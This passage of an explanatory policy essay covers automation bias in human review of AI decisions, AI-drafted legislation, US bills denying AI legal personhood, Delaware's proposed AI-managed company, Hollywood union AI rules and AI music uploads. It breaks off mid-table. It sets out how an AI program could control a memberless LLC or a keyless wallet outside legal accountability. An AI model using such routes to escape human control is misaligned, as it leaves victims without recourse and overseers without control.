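But consistency also spreads mistakes. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms only the people on her own list, and a colleague may notice that her results look odd. Robodebt repeated the same error for hundreds of thousands of people. In asylum cases, a government could get some of the benefit of consistency while leaving the decisions to judges. Software could find judges whose results are far from their colleagues', and a senior judge could review a sample of their cases.

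### Why human approval often fails

The obvious compromise is to let AI propose and a person approve. Its record is poor.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on their answers to a questionnaire. The group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. This may be partly because they agreed with the program, but they also had little time to think about each case, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and many assumed the computer was objective.

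Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer instead of checking for oneself, would be a problem even for a clerk with plenty of time. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students with a computer aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

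Workload makes this worse. Suppose an official gets 100 AI-drafted decisions a day. In seven and a half hours, she has four and a half minutes for each, and if the system is right 98% of the time, two of the drafts are wrong. She can't tell which two without redoing the work on all 100, and then the office has saved no time by using AI. If she approves everything, she will be right 98% of the time and finish sooner.

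She also has to consider blame. She can point to the system if she follows it and it is wrong, but if she overrules it and is wrong, the mistake is entirely hers. Yet when a decision goes badly enough to reach the newspapers, the person who signed it is the obvious one to blame, though she had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British example in which a system wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and claimants had no real way to object because frontline staff also relied on its results.

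The effect isn't universal. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its source. They did not find that pattern among 1,345 civil servants, whom they tested shortly after the childcare scandal had made people wary.

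Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, did better still. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault was producing wrong scores, and found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The workers had information of their own about the case, including what the caller had told them, while the Polish clerks mostly did not.

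That suggests a useful approval rule would require independent information, time to use it, and no penalty for disagreeing. An agency could also plant deliberate mistakes in drafts and count how many its staff catch, as airports do with fake weapons on X-ray screens. Few rules require anything like this. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He thinks the policies can do harm by giving agencies an excuse to use systems they shouldn't use at all. He would require an agency to show, before it uses a system, that the system is suitable and that its form of oversight works.

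### Officials who draft law with AI

AI's advisory role now extends to drafting regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to write them. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work, and the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, reportedly told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect or even a very good rule: "We want good enough." Some staff were alarmed because the department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

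In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a new office that would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

American regulators have to publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review. These steps should catch some of Gemini's mistakes. They would catch fewer if an agency also used AI to read the comments and write the replies, since officials might then sign a rule without anyone at the agency having thought through the objections.

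It is very hard to tell when a legislator has used AI. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt and got back a complete bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. All 36 members of the council voted for it. He waited until the bill became law to reveal how he had written it, because he thought his colleagues might otherwise have refused to vote on it. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent.

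Councillors often vote for bills that aides or lobbyists have written, and the water meter law seems harmless. The more serious risk is that if hundreds of legislators ask the same few models how to deal with theft or rents, their bills may all overlook the same options. No one would notice this by reading a single bill. A legislature could require members to disclose when they have used AI, but Rosário's reason for keeping quiet suggests that they might not comply.

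## Would denying AI legal personhood keep it out?

Albania's Constitutional Court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality, and legislators in several US states want to permanently deny legal personality to all AI. Humans are legal persons, able to own property and sue, because they were born, while companies are legal persons because it is useful to treat them that way. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the legal personhood of companies to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 is traditionally credited with explaining how a monastery could hold rights without having a soul.

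Denying AI legal personhood looks like the simplest barrier, which is why Harari pressed leaders on it at Davos. An AI that isn't a legal person can't own shares, sign a contract or sit on a board in its own right, and enforcing that doesn't require anyone to search an exchange or a campaign advertisement for signs of AI.

Denying AI legal personhood is least effective at restricting speech. An AI without rights can't claim freedom of speech, but the people and companies that publish its output can claim their own, as Kohls did in California. When a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, the company relied on its users' right to receive speech, not on any right of the chatbot's. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

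### What the states have passed

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. The four usually cited are listed below, but their laws don't all do the same thing.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the purpose of reading state statutes, and leaves AI out |
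| Utah | 2024 | Forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or weather, among other things |
| Tennessee | Probably 2026 | The bill, as introduced, excluded AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law |

North Dakota's bill began as a ban on AI personhood, but legislators removed the ban before passing it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) points out that only a general definition remains, which doesn't stop anyone from granting personhood later. Idaho and Utah both kept companies as legal persons.

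Oklahoma came close to joining them. Its House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* in The Regulatory Review, but there is no sign that the bill became law. The essay also lists bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. AI was often an afterthought in these bills. Washington's responded to a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and it listed AI alongside atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Missouri and South Carolina use the same list of 11 categories, with definitions copied from Utah.

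Most of the sponsors are Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, is proposing a law that would deny AI legal personhood and prevent anyone from using it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Idaho and Utah laws deny AI legal personhood and let the courts decide the consequences. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, specifies those consequences.

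The bill forbids anyone to appoint an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a legal entity, or to "any similar role", and makes such an appointment void. This ban comes closer to an exclusion than anything in the enacted laws. It is also very broad, because the bill's definition of AI includes software that runs on "rules-based logic". That definition would probably cover the pension fund's execution algorithm, although nobody is likely to appoint it to one of these roles.

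AI could not legally own or control land, financial accounts or digital assets. Anything an AI system earns or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". But the clause doesn't settle who owns the profits if one company trains a model, another turns it into a trading agent and a customer sets it to work.

The bill would make the owner or user who directed the AI primarily liable for any harm, even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects, although Signal Akron reported incorrectly that the bill makes developers responsible for all harm. Nobody could sue the AI itself, and calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not be a defence.

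However, an "owner" can be a company. A business could put its riskiest agent in a subsidiary with little money. To recover damages from the parent company, a victim would then have to prove one of three things, each difficult to prove from outside: that someone had underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while hiding behind layers of companies.

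The Ohio House of Representatives lists three committee hearings for *House Bill 469*, the last on 13 November 2025, when the trade group TechNet opposed it. The committee had recorded no vote by the summer of 2026, and the bill dies if the legislature doesn't pass it before its term ends on 31 December.

### Companies that obey a program

Suppose that Ohio passes the bill, and a woman there sets up a company with herself as manager. An AI agent tells her what to buy, whom to hire and which contracts to sign, and she does it. The agent holds no office and owns nothing, so she has broken none of the rules above. She is a nominee, much as Victor Miller offered to be in Cheyenne. Miller could have ignored his chatbot whenever he liked, but a company can bind its manager by contract to follow the AI's instructions.

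The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out in 2014 how an AI could get around a lack of legal personhood. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
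3. She transfers money and other property to the company.
4. She resigns, and the company carries on without members under the same agreement.

The company is a legal person, so the program that runs it can use the company's rights even though it has none of its own.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. The Delaware Code defines an LLC as having "1 or more members", and many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days. Bayern answered that some statutes let the operating agreement override this, or that two such companies could each become the other's member. Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, agree that some states allow an LLC with no members, for example after all the partners have died, but add that the legislators probably weren't thinking of AI. A judge might well refuse to apply such a rule to a company run by AI.

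This hardly matters, though, because the first three steps produce most of the effect. If the woman stays on as a member, the company is an ordinary one. She can rewrite the agreement or switch the program off, so the program has less control than an owner would. But she has no reason to do either while it makes her money, and an outsider can't easily tell her company from one whose manager takes a lot of advice. Ohio's ban on "any similar role" might let a court strike down an agreement that names the program, but it wouldn't apply to a manager who does what the program suggests.

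The start-up ClawBank claims to have gone further. It says its agent, Manfred, formed its own company in spring 2026 and has an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet, according to TradeBytes (2026). Claw Times reports that a human still has to co-sign at the start. Delaware's secretary of state has likewise said that an AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the law (Government Technology). But requiring a human signature does little to keep AI out if the person signing doesn't mind what happens next.

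### Wallets without owners

A bank account needs a customer whom the law recognises, even if an AI agent is using her password, but a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't. The wallet consists of a secret number, called the private key, and an address derived from it. To make a payment, the holder of the key uses it to produce a digital signature, and the computers that run the network check the signature against the address. If it matches, the payment goes through without any check that the signer is a person.

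A statute can declare that an AI owns no digital assets without affecting what the AI can spend. Ohio's property clause would at least give a court someone to pursue, since the coins would legally belong to a human or a company. But if only the AI has the key, the owner will be unable to obey a court order to hand over the coins.

This freedom is limited, because exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars have to identify their customers, and the companies behind the main stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze those tokens. An agent will still need a legal person to act for it if it is to rent an office or buy shares on a regulated exchange, but it may not need one to buy computing power or to pay people online who don't ask who is paying them.

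### Delaware's AI companies

A state that closes all these routes for its own companies still has to deal with companies chartered elsewhere. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state that chartered a company to questions about how it runs itself. Gervais and Nay conclude that if a single state allowed companies run by AI, those companies could operate across the country and possibly abroad.

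Delaware, which charters about two thirds of the largest US companies, may become that state. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent. A single member, human or corporate, would put in the money, and the AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, which would block the simplest version of Bayern's pair of companies. Placing an ordinary company between the two might get around that rule.

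The scheme would be a 30-month experiment. A committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists would choose the participants. AICs could not engage in banking, and each would have to tell the people it deals with what it is. The bill is on hold until the legislature returns in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

John Nay and Delaware's secretary of state announced the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail, and that businesses with nowhere to operate lawfully would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in saying so, since Nay's firm, which sells AI for legal work, is leading the work on the framework, and Delaware earns a great deal from chartering companies. But an offshore company still needs customers,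 suppliers and usually a bank, and a state can regulate those.

The main objection is to the liability shield. The member would not have to pay the AIC's debts unless she had failed to fund it adequately or had used it for fraud or a willful violation of the law. Suppose that an AIC has $50,000 of capital and earns $200,000 a year, which its member withdraws as it comes in, and that each year there is a 2% chance that it does $20 million of damage. These figures are invented. The member's expected result for the year is

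$$200{,}000 - 0.02 \times 50{,}000 = 199{,}000$$

dollars, while the result for everyone taken together is

$$200{,}000 - 0.02 \times 20{,}000{,}000 = -200{,}000.$$

She would happily run a business that does more harm than good. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, likewise said that the shield would encourage the use of riskier models (Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). Ordinary companies create the same temptation, but their managers can be fired, sued or sent to prison, which gives them reasons to hold back that an AI manager lacks. Much depends on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves the secretary of state to set.

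Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to shield anyone and says the state wants to define where liability falls (WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*). But the lawyer who drafted the bill told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part would be the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield.

If Delaware goes ahead, other states' laws denying AI personhood may not help them much. Idaho could deal with an AIC without granting personhood to an AI, because the legal person would be the company. An Ohioan injured by an AIC could probably sue it under Ohio law, but the draft makes Delaware law govern whether she can collect from the AIC's member. Ohio could pass a statute overriding the usual deference to the chartering state, but it would have to defend that statute in court.

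Some states already let code manage a company. Since 2021, Wyoming has recognised "algorithmically managed" organisations as LLCs. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 and decided a few years later that software is not a person.

### Who answers for the harm?

Supporters of laws denying AI personhood mostly talk about accountability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and worries that the operator of a self-driving car could blame a crash on the software (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, gives this worry a firmer legal basis. If an AI were a person in the way a company is, its victims might be able to sue only the AI, which may have no money, and courts rarely let victims sue the people behind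 a company.

That is a good reason not to grant AI personhood, but a weaker reason to pass a law against it, since Kalantry notes that no court has ever granted it. An operator can also try to blame the software without calling it a person, by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what it did. California addresses that argument by barring defendants from claiming as a defence that the AI acted autonomously, and the rule doesn't depend on any theory of what a person is.

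Critics add that simply denying AI personhood can leave nobody responsible. If a program with its own wallet keeps running after its owner dies or disappears, Idaho's law rules out suing the program and doesn't assign responsibility to anyone else. Ohio's bill does, but a court would still have to find that person. This is the best argument for something like an AIC, which would at least have an address, a log of its actions and some money. However, AICs would only solve the problem if the programs that cause trouble registered.

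The other complaint is that the laws are premature. Ohio's bill declares AI "nonsentient" for all legal purposes, and when Claggett was asked how he could be sure, he answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, and Rost suggests that legislators should have to renew them every ten years.

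Renewal would be a very small burden on the supporters. They don't need the declaration about consciousness either, because the law has never tied personhood to consciousness. The law treats companies as persons even though they feel nothing, and it treats dogs, which feel pain, as property. Delaware's draft avoids the question by presuming that an AI agent intended whatever a sensible person would have foreseen, so a court can apply rules about intent without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

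A bill introduced in New Jersey in October 2026 takes another route to accountability by treating chatbots as consumer products. Providers would be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill would make some uses of AI too expensive to continue, but it would not bar AI from any area.

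Hoel and Aguirre want something closer to an exclusion. They fear that almost any right granted to AI will lead to more, and that companies run only by machines would eventually disempower people. They would require a human being to control every AI system, and would also require registration and decisions that a court can read. That would rule out Bayern's company without members. The woman in Ohio who signs whatever her agent drafts could still claim to be in control, but a victim would at least know whom to sue.

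## Why keep AI out of film and television, and have unions managed it?

Mondaq's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* explains that under the Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, generative AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person. Studios may still use AI, but they cannot treat it as an author when deciding credit and pay. The writers had been on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year and won its own rules on AI.

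### Which objections support a ban?

Lost work is the strongest argument for keeping AI out of film and television. If a film has a computer-generated police officer who resembles no real person, the producer has no one to ask for consent, and the actor who would have played the part earns nothing. A compulsory payment into an actors' fund would replace some of the income, but it wouldn't give young actors any experience. Writers fear a more gradual loss of work. Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, describes AI as a looming threat at a time when studios were already giving more work to fewer writers.

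The evidence on how AI affects jobs is poor. CVL Economics, a consultancy, surveyed 300 entertainment executives for a report published in January 2024. Three quarters said generative AI had already helped their division to cut or merge jobs, and CVL projected that it would disrupt about 118,500 US jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, roughly a fifth of the total. Artists' groups, including the Animation Guild, commissioned the report, and its projection relies on what executives expected. Employment has fallen sharply, but AI probably explains little of the early decline. Television writing jobs fell 42% in the 2023–24 season, according to the WGA, but the streaming boom was ending and strikes had stopped production. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA still blames the loss of jobs on a contraction of the industry.

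One strong objection is that AI uses people's faces and scripts without permission, but consent and payment can resolve it. A voice actor who licenses a copy of her voice on terms she likes no longer has this complaint. An extra who needs the work may feel unable to refuse, which is a reason for a union to negotiate the terms. Training is harder to resolve this way, because a model can learn from thousands of performances without its output resembling any of them. Each actor's share is too small to bargain over alone, so this objection supports collective licences.

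Audiences may also value a work more because a person made it. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures, all made by an AI image generator, and said that humans had made some of them. People rated the supposedly human pictures higher, especially for profundity and worth. This supports labeling AI work rather than banning it, because labels let viewers who care avoid it without depriving those who don't. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but about half had little confidence that they could.

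Survey answers may not predict what people watch. According to BGR's *Netflix is starting to use AI*, the Netflix documentary *What Jennifer Did* was the service's most-watched film worldwide in April 2024, while viewers were complaining online that it contained AI-altered photographs of its subject. The executive producer said the photographs were real but didn't clearly answer whether anyone had used AI on them. Most of the audience had probably never heard of the dispute.

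The last objection is that cheap AI-made material will crowd out everything else. A streaming service can show a viewer only a few dozen titles at a time, so a good film becomes hard to find if thousands of AI-made ones arrive every day. The AI-made films may also be alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that AI-generated ideas helped people write short stories that readers enjoyed more, but the stories were more similar to each other. Of the objections, this one is closest to Kulveit and colleagues' fear that culture will stop needing human participants. It justifies limits on what platforms accept or promote, but it is a weak argument against minor uses of AI, such as a director painting out a telephone wire.

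### The 2023 agreements

Suppose a production company has a chatbot write a thriller and then hires a writer to fix it. Without the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, the company could offer her the fee for a rewrite, which is lower than the fee for a new script. Under the contract, she counts as the first writer, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the guild's eastern branch. The company must tell her that the draft came from AI. She may use AI herself if the company agrees, but the company can't require her to.

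The producer can still ask for the chatbot draft, but this doesn't reduce the writer's fee. The rule covers only AI text that nobody has previously published or otherwise exploited, so a studio might try to get around it by publishing an AI-written comic book and then hiring someone to adapt it.

SAG-AFTRA's agreement has very different rules for digital replicas, which copy a real performer's voice or likeness, and synthetic performers, which copy no identifiable person. Under SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a producer who wants to scan an actress must normally give her 48 hours' notice and get her separately signed consent. The producer also needs her consent to use the replica, with a reasonably specific description of the use, unless the result stays substantially as performed or as scripted. The employer owns the replica but needs new consent for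 each further project, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024).

The producer must pay the actor for the days she would have worked. If she earns $2,000 a day and her replica performs scenes that would have taken three days, she is owed $6,000, plus residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again. She gets nothing extra if her existing fee covers those days, if she also appears in the scene in person, or if she is a better-paid performer on a flat fee for the film. Replacing her with her replica therefore saves little on her wages. It can still save the cost of a set, and of the make-up artist and camera crew, whom this contract does not protect.

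The rules on synthetic performers were much weaker. A studio that wanted one for a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", so the payment could be zero. These requirements didn't apply to non-human characters. If a studio broke them, the union could win money but couldn't have the synthetic performer removed from the film.

### The 2026 agreements

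Both unions signed four-year contracts in 2026, a year longer than usual. The WGA's contract keeps the 2023 terms and also requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it can't veto it.

SAG-AFTRA won more. The table compares its contracts, using the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

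| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from footage, without a scan | Definition required the performer's physical participation | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Replica that the producer did not create | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
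| Use of a replica during a strike | Allowed if the performer had already consented | Barred where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Storage | No rules | Restricted access and reasonable security |
| Licences to train public AI systems on performances | Regular talks about pay, if any | Notice of each paid licence, and talks on request |

People had expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", a payment for each role given to a synthetic performer, equal to what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios would not consider it, and judges that no union could negotiate an outright ban. Instead, the studios agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" over both a human actor and a digital replica. If a producer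 says a stunt is too dangerous for anyone to perform, for example, the union can ask why a stunt performer's replica wouldn't do.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so a great deal depends on what happens if the two sides disagree. The union can go to an arbitrator, whose award may exceed what a human would have earned. Suppose that an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer $5,000. If the studio thinks there is a probability $p$ of having to pay damages $D$, it gains by replacing the actor as long as

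$$pD < 45{,}000.$$

If damages were limited to the actor's pay, the studio would go ahead unless it thought it had at least a 90% chance of losing. With damages of $200,000, a 22.5% chance would be enough to deter it. A Tilly Tax would have been a more reliable deterrent, because it would have added $50,000 to the cost every time.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty itself will discourage studios. He also expects each case to take about a month, which would disrupt a shooting schedule. But uncertainty could also help the studios, because if an arbitrator accepted a weak justification, every other producer could copy it.

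The definition also has a gap, because the contract now defines a "synthetic" as an AI performer that no natural person voices. A producer could apparently hire an actor to record the dialogue over two days, generate the face and body, and avoid the clause. The union has argued that the clause will limit AI performers to a few edge cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Members approved the contract with 91.4% of the vote, but turnout was only 19.3%.

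### Tilly Norwood

The tax was named after Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young woman generated by Particle6, a production company in London. In September 2025 its founder, Eline Van der Velden, said at an industry event in Zurich that talent agents were interested in representing the character. SAG-AFTRA replied that Tilly Norwood was not an actor and that the technology behind it had been trained on the work of countless performers without permission or payment. Van der Velden, an actor herself, called it a work of art and denied that it would replace anyone.

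Particle6's synthetic performer has mostly appeared in publicity. In March 2026 the company released a music video, along with an Instagram post in the character's name about looking forward to the Oscars, according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). That spring, studio sources told TheWrap that using a synthetic performer was still hypothetical for them.

Tilly Norwood is an easy case for a rule against AI performers, because the company advertised that the character was artificial. An artificial hotel clerk with two lines in a crime series would be much harder to notice.

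### The Academy's rules

On 1 May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, barred synthetic performers from its acting prizes. The Los Angeles Times' *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* (2026) reports that, to be eligible, roles must be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and screenplays must be "human-authored". The rules cover films released in 2026, for the March 2027 ceremony. A year earlier the Academy had said only that AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the work. Telegraph India's *Oscars 2027 to disqualify AI in acting and writing* notes that this is still the position in other categories.

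This does exclude AI, though only from a prize. The Academy can enforce it more easily than a government could, since producers have to apply and the Academy may ask them how they used AI, but it still relies largely on honest answers. People could also disagree about whether a script is "human-authored" if the screenwriter took a plot twist from a chatbot, which the WGA contract allows if the company consents.

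The acting rule should be easier to apply. An AI likeness of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, is due to appear in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. Under SAG-AFTRA's contract, a dead performer's representatives can consent to a replica, but the replica's performance still wouldn't be a human one. Adrien Brody's performance in *The Brutalist*, which won him an Oscar in 2025, is a less clear case. The film's editor used AI to improve Brody's Hungarian pronunciation, but Brody gave the performance, so he would probably still qualify.

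The Academy has not finished drafting its AI rules. In October its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, said they would have to deal with copyright, transparency and disclosure, according to IT之家's *奥斯卡定调* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview with Variety.

### What viewers can't see

Outsiders can establish little about how a film used AI. After press screenings of David Fincher's Netflix film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* in November 2026, several reviewers complained about generative AI. Two of them did not specify which elements they meant, and another commentator thought it appeared mainly in recreations of one actor's character, according to MEAWW's *Is there AI in ‘The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth’?* (2026).

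According to Taylor's *David Fincher used AI to construct a scene in Cliff Booth*, Fincher said he had used AI to make wigs move like real hair, shift actors' eye lines and build a whole beach scene without the actors present. He also used it to adjust actors' lips so he could combine the best reading of a line with the best-looking take. Conventional re-recording accounted for about 5% of the film and AI did the rest of the dialogue work, according to UA.News' *Director David Fincher confirms AI use in Cliff Booth film*. The early complaints that MEAWW describes don't mention dialogue.

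The union contracts allow all of this if the actors consent where their consent is required. Some fans have threatened a boycott, but we can't tell how many people stayed away from the posts Salinas collected in *Fans threaten to boycott David Fincher's new Netflix film with Brad Pitt*.

Scripts are even harder to check than pictures. Viewers hear only the finished dialogue, which may have gone through ten drafts, and only people inside the production know where the first draft came from. The WGA's disclosure rule therefore depends on a company telling its writers the truth, or on a colleague willing to complain.

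Dubbing actors are the most likely to lose work to AI dubbing, but the right to refuse it belongs to the actor being dubbed. From July 2027, an American actor will be able to refuse the use of a replica of his voice in a Portuguese dub. If he agrees to it, the Brazilian who would have dubbed him loses the job and has no say under the American contract.

### Studios as customers of AI companies

The studios object to unlicensed copying of their own material. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 for reproducing their characters. That December, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, make clips with Disney characters. The licence covered only masked, animated and creature characters, and no actor's likeness, according to Inverse's *Disney's Latest Non-Deal Could Signal A Major AI Vibe Shift*.

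OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, and its agreement with Disney collapsed before any money changed hands (Lang (2026), *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*). This was a product failure, not a sign that Disney had turned against AI. In November Disney announced a multi-year partnership with Adobe to build models trained on its own characters, settings and styles, which the companies call "human-centered and artist-led" (Manfredi (2026), *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Disney's theme park designers already use one of these models to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art.

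The new notice rules may not cover this arrangement. SAG-AFTRA's rule applies when a producer is paid to let an outside company train a publicly available system on performances, but Disney is commissioning models for its own use. The concept artists whose work the models speed up belong to neither union's bargaining unit.

Copyright may restrain the studios more than their union contracts do. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work whose only author is a machine can't be copyrighted in the United States. A company that makes its money from characters it owns therefore has good reason to keep a person involved in creating them. But it may need only a few people for that, and the law doesn't require it to keep the rest of its staff.

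### Producers outside the contracts

The agreements bind only the producers that sign them. SAG-AFTRA's power over other producers comes from its members, who aren't supposed to work anywhere in the world for a producer that has no union contract. A producer that needs a famous American actor therefore has to accept the union's terms. The union has the least power over producers that use entirely synthetic casts, because they don't need its members.

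Union terms already cover only part of the work on micro-dramas, which are serials in very short episodes for phones. When a major studio makes one, performers' pay is negotiable and many of the usual terms don't apply, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The union may ask for talks if a studio starts producing them on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for performers who negotiate on their own.

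Production can also move abroad. A British company that hired no SAG-AFTRA members could cast Tilly Norwood without notifying the union, and an American streaming service could then buy the finished film, as such services already buy foreign series. British actors are seeking protections of their own through their union, Equity. In an indicative ballot in December 2025, over 99% of the members who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure those protections.

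Legislation can cover people whom no union represents. Since January 2025, California has made some contract clauses unenforceable if they let a digital replica do work the performer would have done in person. A clause is unenforceable when it doesn't describe the replica's use reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The law protects performers' consent, so it doesn't cover a synthetic performer who resembles nobody.

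### Film-makers with small budgets

A wider ban would be harder on some film-makers than on Disney. Netflix used generative AI to show a building collapsing in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine series released in 2025. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with ordinary tools, and that the show couldn't otherwise have afforded it. He was promoting his company's methods, but the claim is plausible for a single effects shot. If the shot could not have been made without AI, using AI took no work from effects artists.

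Cheap software has opened up film-making before. *Flow*, a Latvian film made for about €3.5 million with free animation software, won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025 against *Inside Out 2*, which cost around $200 million. *Flow* did not depend on generative AI, so it shows what a talented director can do with inexpensive tools, but not that generative AI is necessary.

The same savings can threaten other people's work. In February 2024, after seeing demonstrations of Sora, the film-maker Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studios, partly because he might no longer need to build sets or travel to locations. He also warned that many people in the industry would lose their jobs. Sora lasted only two more years, but the construction workers had already lost the project.

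Under a rule against replacing human performers, like SAG-AFTRA's, a director with little money could still use AI to generate a collapsing building, but the rule would burden someone who can't afford a cast. Exempting student films and tiny productions would remove the protection from actors at the start of their careers, since many get their first parts there.

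## Can music services keep AI-generated songs out?

A producer who wants a famous American actor has to accept her union's terms, but anyone can put a song on a streaming service by paying a distributor a small fee. The service receives an audio file, a title and an artist's name. To keep AI-generated music out, it has to work out from these whether AI generated the song. The French service Deezer has been doing this since January 2025 and publishes its figures, so music provides the best-measured attempt to exclude AI by detecting it.

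### Uploads and listening

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), these tracks made up more than half of new music on peak days in June. The table adds earlier figures from Deezer (2025), WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

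| Date | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
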